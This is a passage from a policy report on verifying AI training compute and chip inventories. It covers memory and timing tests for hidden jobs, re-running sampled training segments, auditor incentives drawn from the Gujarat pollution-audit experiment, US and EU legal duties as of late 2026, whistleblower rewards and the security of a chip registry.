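A verifier can look for undeclared jobs, which re-running cannot find, by testing whether a machine has enough free memory to run them. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces to be returned within a short deadline. If the operator has deleted a tenth of the data to fit another job, each request has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a missing piece, so 29 requests give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

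The operator might keep the missing pieces on another machine and fetch them when asked, but that takes longer. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. The timer has to be close to the machine because ordinary network delays could hide such a small difference. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's.

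Filling every byte also interrupts normal work. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. While a declared job is running, the verifier could instead ask for pieces of the declared model, but that would show only that the model was present and wouldn't rule out other data alongside it.

To test whether a chip is busy, Monfared and colleagues gave an Nvidia T4 GPU hash puzzles to solve while it was running a language model. A model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the answers moderately, and one that used about 9 gigabytes slowed them more. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. Even an average over 100 puzzles therefore has a standard error of about 10 per cent, so a small hidden job could be hard to distinguish from random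 variation. Puzzles that the chip must solve one step at a time give much steadier timings.

An operator could pause its hidden job whenever a puzzle arrived, so Monfared and colleagues also propose a memory test at random moments, with waits of up to two minutes in their experiments. This is meant to force the operator to keep the test data on the chip all the time, but the operator could still answer from an identical GPU elsewhere. The researchers describe all these measurements as indicators rather than proofs.

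A proof would have to show that the chip did only the permitted work. The mathematics looks manageable for a chip that is supposed to be idle, at least in simplified models that leave out the disk and the ordinary processor. For a chip with a permitted job, the known approach disguises the program with cryptographic methods that are far too slow for practical use. Both arguments are informal sketches and may contain major errors, so a treaty should not yet depend on either.

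### One training job from commitment to re-run

Cankaya's worked example follows a single request sent to a trained model. The version below adapts it to training, and nobody has tested this version. It uses the training run from earlier sections, in which 10,000 accelerators work for 30 days at 40 per cent utilization. Suppose the run consists of 100,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the model slightly, and the developer saves the model's state after every tenth step.

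1. Before the run, the developer commits to the training code, the data, the number format and the random seed that generates the starting model.
2. During the run, taps hash everything that enters or leaves the cluster, including each saved state on its way to storage. The developer and the verifier both receive the hashes and note the time.
3. After the run, the verifier chooses 300 of the 10,000 ten-step segments at random.
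4. The developer puts the saved state, the training data and the technical records for each chosen segment into the isolated room. The computers there check that everything matches the earlier hashes.
5. All three sets of computers repeat the ten steps and compare the result with the next saved state.
6. The room releases the agreed verdict and the operation count, but no part of the model or data.

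If all 300 segments match, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the full 10,000 are false. That limits the work hidden in false segments to about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold. The verifier can multiply the FLOP count from a typical segment by 10,000 to get the total, then compare it with what the chips could have done, as in a compute balance.

The starting model would also help show whether the developer can leave an earlier failed attempt out of its EU total. If the committed seed reproduces the starting model, the run began from scratch. Otherwise, the developer has to explain where the starting model came from.

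The verifier can also check the times of the hashes, since saved states should arrive about 259 seconds apart. If a re-run on equivalent hardware completes the ten steps between saved states in only 200 seconds, nearly a quarter of the chips' time is unaccounted for. The verifier would need power readings or memory tests for the other 90,000 accelerators in the fleet, which the developer might declare idle.

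The cost depends heavily on how often the developer saves the model. This table assumes each saved state takes 4.8 terabytes, which is plausible for a model with 400 billion parameters, and uses the disk price from Cankaya and colleagues.

| Model saved every | Storage for the run | Cost of disks | Computing for three re-runs of 300 segments, as a share of the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 480 petabytes | €8.6 million | 0.9% |
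| 10 steps | 48 petabytes | €860,000 | 9% |
| 100 steps | 4.8 petabytes | €86,000 | 90% |

Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping the cost below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1 per cent. If the cluster trained continuously, saving every tenth step would require audit machines about 9 per cent as large as the cluster, just under the 10 per cent limit. Saving every step needs far less computing, but the developer has to buy more disks for each new run until the verifier allows it to erase the old disks.

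Training is also harder to tap than answering requests. Saving 4.8 terabytes every 259 seconds averages about 148 gigabits a second, and the traffic would come in bursts well above that rate. The tap also has to surround the whole cluster because the accelerators exchange data constantly. Cankaya suggests that taps on internal links may have to capture random samples of the traffic.

A check can fail without fraud. If the developer cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the cause could be a false record, a false claim or a technical fault. If the three sets of computers disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room and both sides investigate.

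Even honest runs would produce some of these problems. At one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rate Cankaya and colleagues use, this run would have about 144 failures, and about four of the 300 chosen segments would include one. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on how to treat a segment that stopped partway through and restarted.

### Trusted chips or outside devices

Cankaya argues that researchers should largely give up trying to make advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving components, and that even an electron microscope would struggle to reveal the change. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded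 only with very simple chips. In Cankaya's system, each side brings its own computers, and the only parts that both have to inspect are simple ones such as glass splitters.

To make the shared device trustworthy in itself, Petrie and colleagues would publish its full design and let every party monitor the supply chain. Gloria Z also thinks hardware can become much easier to audit, and points to projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes open designs for security chips. But an open design does not prove that a factory followed it, and Gloria Z regards the manufacturers' control of signing keys as one of the hardest remaining problems.

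Both approaches put the operator's secrets at risk. Outside devices put the verifier's computers in the same room as the operator's model and customer data, where leaking even a few bits could matter. A sabotaged computer could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. An enclosure keeps the secrets next to the chip and releases only agreed statements, but a hidden flaw in a shared design could expose every chip that uses it, and a software update cannot remove a flaw in the silicon.

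Cankaya wants outside devices that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months. The operator would have to accept guards, sensors, limits on who can touch the machines and control over every cable. Enclosures should interfere less with daily work and would protect a chip wherever it went, but they would have to be built into new chips, so accelerators already in use would remain unprotected.

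Sealed chips are also harder to maintain. If the tamper sensor gave one false alarm per 1,000 chips a year, false alarms would erase the keys of about 100 working chips a year in a fleet of 100,000. That would add more than a fifth to the 450 replacements expected from ordinary failures.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might be lying. A domestic regulator may trust the chip manufacturer more than the operator, so it could accept signed reports long before a foreign government would. Rival states cannot make that assumption if one side has jurisdiction over the manufacturer. For them, outside devices look like the better choice at large, known sites with existing chips.

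Outside devices are harder to use at small sites. An operator with 100,000 accelerators can afford a guarded room and three sets of audit computers, but a company with 64 accelerators in a rented cage probably cannot. Thirteen such companies would still hold enough chips between them to reach the EU threshold in a year. Protection built into the chip would be more useful at these sites, if manufacturers can make it trustworthy.

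## Divided custody, independent auditors and legal duties

Some of the measuring devices in the previous section exist only as proposals or simulations, so for now honest records depend largely on people checking one another. The basic safeguard is separation of duties, which means no one person can move an item, record the move and approve the count. Smirnov could hide his theft at Luch partly because he both weighed the uranium and recorded the weights.

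A large AI developer or cloud provider already has separate departments that could divide the work:

| Department | What it does | What it should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Orders chips and chooses suppliers | Confirm deliveries or edit the asset register |
| Data-centre staff | Install, move, repair and remove chips | Approve disposals or the stock count |
| Cluster administrators | Assign jobs and maintain the scheduler | Edit stored logs or prepare the compute report |
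| Finance | Pays suppliers and bills customers | Enter storerooms or change delivery records |
| Compliance | Organises counts and holds suspicious shipments | Handle hardware or answer only to the managers it checks |

Under this arrangement, finance has to approve the write-off of an accelerator, and someone from compliance has to read its serial number before it leaves the building. A technician who wants to steal a working accelerator and record it as scrapped therefore needs two other people to help or be careless. Software permissions have to be divided too, because an administrator who can grant permissions in the asset register, the disposal system and the scheduler can take on every role. A company with 64 accelerators and a handful of staff may have too few people to separate the tasks, so it would need an outsider to do the count.

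A two-person rule is stricter. It requires two authorised people to be present for a single sensitive act, such as opening the spares storeroom or deleting a log file. The rule works much better if the two people cannot choose each other. Two dishonest team members who write the roster themselves can work together whenever they like. If pairs are drawn at random from a team of 50, those two have a 1 in 1,225 chance of being paired in any one draw. With a new draw on each of 250 working days, they still have about an 18 per cent chance of sharing at least one shift in a year.

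Both safeguards also fail when senior people order the cheating. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that senior people got the compliance department's holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. A company can make this harder by requiring a board committee to approve lifting any hold, and by letting an outside auditor choose the counting team and the rooms it visits. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that a new compliance officer would report to both its chief executive and its board, according to EconoTimes. Reporting to the board matters most if the chief executive is under suspicion. But if the whole company is deceiving a regulator, the verifier needs records from another party.

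### Matching records from parties with different interests

A shipment of 100 eight-chip servers, with 800 accelerators in total, could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a year. A chip maker sells the accelerators to a server maker, which sells the finished servers to a cloud provider, which rents them to a customer. An electricity supplier powers the building that houses them. If the cloud provider wants to lie about the servers, whose help it needs depends on what it lies about.

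| False claim by the cloud provider | Who holds a contradicting record | Who would have to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Only 90 servers arrived | Server maker, carrier, perhaps customs | Server maker and carrier, plus customs staff if they counted the servers |
| All 100 are in the declared building, though 50 have left | Electricity supplier, if the servers are supposed to be busy | Nobody, if the provider lists the 50 as boxed spares |
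| The customer used all the chips in June, though the provider ran its own job on half | The customer | The customer |
| Ten servers went to a recycler | The recycler | The recycler |

The chip maker can confirm that 800 accelerators with particular serial numbers exist, but its sales records may stop at the server maker. The electricity supplier can help only if the missing servers make up a noticeable part of the load. Fifty servers draw about 0.7 megawatts, which would be half the expected server load at a site with only these 100 servers. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, the meter's ordinary error could hide their absence.

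Matching is therefore strongest for deliveries and weakest for what happens afterwards. It also works only when the parties want different things. A seller wants payment for everything it delivered and a buyer does not want to pay for servers that never came, so each has a reason to correct the other's count. But both want the sale to go ahead, so neither has much reason to question a false destination. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that end-use certificates are essentially buyers' own statements about what they will do with goods, and that people planning to evade export controls will not admit it. A verifier should check quantities with the seller, but a power company or landlord would be a better source on location.

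US law gives sellers only a limited reason to follow chips after a sale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells a chip unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert it. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a seller may not deliberately avoid the answers. Foreign resellers are legally liable too, but US officials would often need another government's help to see their records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through every document from factory to data centre. They rate its effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures.

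Records can also differ for innocent reasons. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported global revenue from chip sales, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that most advanced chips recorded as sales to the country go straight to other destinations. An auditor who compared billing addresses with data-centre inventories would find a large discrepancy in Singapore, most of it presumably legitimate, so it would be better to start with delivery addresses.

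### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Someone still has to collect these records and inspect the hardware, and an auditor hired by the operator has a reason to please it. Economists tested how much this matters in Gujarat, a state in western India where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules already looked quite strict in other ways. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than the estimated cost of taking all the required measurements, so many auditors were probably not taking them.

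Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The changes had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, roughly $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
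- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look believable without attracting the regulator's attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, which lowered the rate to about 6 per cent.

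Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other. This is probably the most useful finding for designing an audit scheme, because it suggests that the same firm can be truthful under one set of incentives and misleading under another, so checking auditors' qualifications would not have solved the problem.

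The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Accurate reports put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

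A much larger study of factory audits fits the Gujarat results. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and when the same individual had audited the factory before. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because the auditors were not assigned at random, so the factories that paid for their own audits may simply have been better run.

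### Accredited auditors for chips

The United States has no system for accrediting export auditors. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a 2026 proposal by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, describes how BIS could create one. Companies importing AI chips would have to hire an accredited audit firm, which would make random visits, verify the number of servers and examine a few closely. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise a firm that failed to carry it out. Accountancy firms, inspection companies and manufacturers could apply for accreditation.

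Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. That comes to 840 a year. BIS conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods and has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so it could not easily do the inspections itself. Aarne and Grunewald think that 6 to 14 full-time staff at BIS could run the programme.

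One estimate puts the cost of inspections at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that includes travel and a test of working hardware. But even ten times that cost would be only 0.05 per cent of the purchase price, so cost is not a strong objection to auditing large fleets.

The 95 per cent figure is less certain, because it depends on inspectors noticing that the chip is missing. If visits come at random times and each has only a 50 per cent chance of exposing a diversion, perhaps because the replicas are good, the chance of detection within six months falls from 95 per cent to about 78 per cent. This is because the chance of missing the diversion rises from 0.05 to its square root, about 0.22.

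The Gujarat experiment supports only part of this proposal. Importers would choose and pay their auditors, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system. Accreditation and the threat of losing it resemble safeguards that Gujarat already had when its auditors filed false reports. The experiment supports a different version much better, in which BIS assigns the auditors at random, pays them from a pool funded by importers, and has someone else repeat a fifth of the inspections. For a million chips, that would mean 14 repeat visits a month.

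Random assignment would also have made it harder to arrange for a particular auditor, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, where one auditor never saw the staged servers in person. However, the money at stake is much larger than in Gujarat. A dishonest auditor has a financial reason to refuse a bribe only if:

chance of a back-check × loss if caught > bribe

If there is a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, the auditor must stand to lose more than five times the bribe to be deterred. The 27 servers in the Lui case cost about $7.6 million. If a smuggler offered a tenth of that, $760,000, the auditor would need to risk losing more than $3.8 million. This is more than a year's fees for auditing a million chips, so losing accreditation might not be enough to deter a small audit firm. A large accountancy firm also has other business and a reputation to protect, but BIS would probably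 need heavy fines or criminal penalties to deter smaller ones.

Back-checks also work only if the second inspector can determine what is true. To check hardware, both inspectors would need the power-on tests and attestation described in the section on inspection. To check compute totals, they would need protected logs or outside measurements, because the second inspector cannot observe computation that has already finished.

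### Legal duties in December 2026

A law can require a company to keep records, report them or let somebody check them. Heim and colleagues treat keeping and reporting as separate roles for cloud providers. The difference matters to a verifier because a company that only has to keep records may hold a false inventory for years before anyone asks to see it. A company that has to report its inventory regularly must commit to a figure, but nobody necessarily checks that figure.

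Under ordinary US export rules, companies must keep documents about export transactions for five years, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Export Control Audits*. The rules do not require inventory logs, so a company can comply fully and still have no document showing which chips it holds today. The exception for specially approved foreign sites, mentioned in the section on material balances, applies to what BIS calls data-centre validated end users. BIS also coordinates site visits under its wider validated end-user programme.

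BIS can require a company to undergo an audit as part of a settlement, but only after a violation. In 2013 it suspended one company's fine on the condition that the company hire an unaffiliated auditor to examine its exports, as the National Law Review reports. The company had to submit the results within 15 months or risk losing its export privileges for a year.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a licensing rule for five countries that adds reporting requirements. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that shipments to companies with US headquarters or US parents need no licence if exporters meet reporting requirements. That exemption could cover some of the largest fleets in those countries. The reports record chip movements but do not show the current stock.

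The same rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A foreign data centre needs a licence to give a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other places access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, an H100 scores about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilization, these would take about 386 days to reach the EU threshold for training compute, so a customer who rented up to the US limit for a year would come close to that threshold.

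Data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly, which should make it harder to divide a large rental among shell companies. The rule's effective date is 19 November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. The rule is interim and open to public comment for 60 days, so its details may change.

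In early December, the Chip Security Act was still awaiting the final vote on the annual defence package. Eastland notes that Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the bill's chances looked good. The Trump administration discussed the bill and two related ones with lawmakers in November but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

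The House committee's version, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted. Because the department could choose the method, the bill might create a duty to be audited or only to transmit a location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, that location signals would be the cheapest option. According to the article, the bill would help officials find diverted chips but would not let them switch the chips off.

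The EU AI Act regulates models rather than chip inventories. Article 53 and Annex XI require providers of general-purpose models to document the computation and time used in training and to supply this information on request. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Articles 91 and 92 allow it to demand documents, obtain access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But these two articles do not mention entering a data centre to count chips, and a developer that hides a training run has no documentation for the Commission to request.

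On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor appointed under the accord could help verify a company's compute accounts only if that company allowed the audit to cover them.

| Rule | Keep records | Report | Submit to checks | Status in early December 2026 |
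|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US export rules | Transactions, not inventories | Shipment details before export | BIS checks some shipments | In force |
| Data-centre validated end users | Inventory logs | Twice a year | Site visits | In force |
| November licensing rule | Evidence about customers' ownership | Licence-exempt shipments | Licence review | In force, interim |
| Chip Security Act | Depends on the method Commerce chooses | Possibly location | Possibly audits | Not yet law |
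| EU AI Act | Training compute | Models above the threshold | Documents and model access | In force |
| White House accord | Not a legal duty | Not a legal duty | External auditor, voluntarily | Signed, unenforceable |

On this evidence, the only broad duty to keep a running inventory of chips applies to a special category of foreign data centres. Export rules do not require a developer with 100,000 accelerators in the United States to keep one, though it may do so for its own purposes.

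Even the existing checks have not always led to action. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS staff did not consistently review completed post-shipment checks on time, or use them effectively to hold potential violators accountable (Commerce OIG, 2026). The audit concerned controlled exports to China (Salehi, 2026, *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*), and BIS accepted its two recommendations. The finding is a serious problem for any auditor scheme, because operators have little reason to fear accurate inspection reports if BIS leaves them unread. The plants in Gujarat presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to punish bad readings.

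### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know about a false record long before an auditor arrives. Tips exposed more frauds in the ACFE survey than any other method. But employees who report their employer risk losing their jobs, and may doubt that the government will act.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, people who report export violations to BIS would receive 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty, along with confidentiality and protection against retaliation (Grunewald, 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*). BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. For the $7.6 million of servers in the Lui case, the maximum penalty would be $15.2 million and the reward between about $1.5 million and $4.6 million. A junior employee at an audit firm could earn more by reporting the $760,000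 bribe in the earlier example than by taking a share of it.

The bill copies an SEC programme that has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Penalties would fund the new programme, so BIS would not need extra money from Congress. Grunewald notes that employees might exaggerate in the hope of a reward, but the SEC requires a statement under oath and bans people who file frivolous reports. Slow investigations could also deter whistleblowers, because few people will risk their careers for a payment that might take ten years.

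Foreign resellers are the hardest problem because many have no assets in the United States and could not pay a large fine, and without a fine there is no reward. The programme would therefore work best against large companies with US business, even though small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia seem to handle much of the smuggling.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved a companion version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). A bill also needs a House vote and the president's signature to become law.

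The rewards would cover only export violations. An engineer who knew that a developer had understated the compute used in a training run in the United States would have no claim unless chips had also been exported illegally. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act, which would include a false compute figure. Those protections cover retaliation but don't offer a share of the fine.

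### Trade secrets and a central chip registry

An auditor who checks chips and compute properly will learn things that a company's rivals would like to know, including the size of its fleet, the layout of its buildings and the names of its customers. Random assignment makes this worse by exposing the information to more people. If a new pair of inspectors came every month, 24 outsiders would see a developer's floor plan in a year, rather than two if the pair never changed. The audit scheme could limit what inspectors take away, for instance by having them check serial numbers on site and tell BIS only how many they tested, how many failed and the details of the failures.

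Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers can estimate a customer's compute use from non-confidential information they largely already have, without reading the customer's code or data. This protects the customer's model better than it protects the provider's commercial details. US export filings offer a precedent for keeping such details private, because enforcement agencies can see the filings but the public cannot.

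A central registry would create a larger security risk. The registry of exported chips that Avellar and Grunewald propose would let BIS notice when two companies claimed the same chip. But a thief or foreign intelligence service that copied the registry would learn who owned the world's most valuable computing hardware, and perhaps where to find it. Anyone who could secretly edit the registry could make a smuggled chip look legitimate.

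Hashing the entries securely would prevent BIS from spotting duplicates. Each entry, like a log record, would need its own random number to stop an attacker from guessing its contents, so the same chip would produce a different hash in each company's list. As a compromise, a separate body could use a secret key to turn serial numbers into codes. The same chip would always get the same code, and a thief who stole only the registry could not recover the serial numbers, but the body holding the key would become a target itself.

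The regulator would also need separation of duties. The staff who edit the registry should not choose which chips to inspect, and an outside party should regularly receive and keep a hash of the whole database so that BIS employees could not alter old entries unnoticed. Chip locations are the most dangerous part of the registry, so BIS could leave them with the owners and ask only for the locations of chips it had selected. Each owner would have to commit to a hashed list of locations beforehand so that it could not invent locations after learning which chips were selected.

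A breach would be more serious if a registry controlled whether chips could run. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, the congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to propose operating licences for advanced processors in 2027. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. A stolen inventory list would expose where chips were, but an attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to stop them from working.
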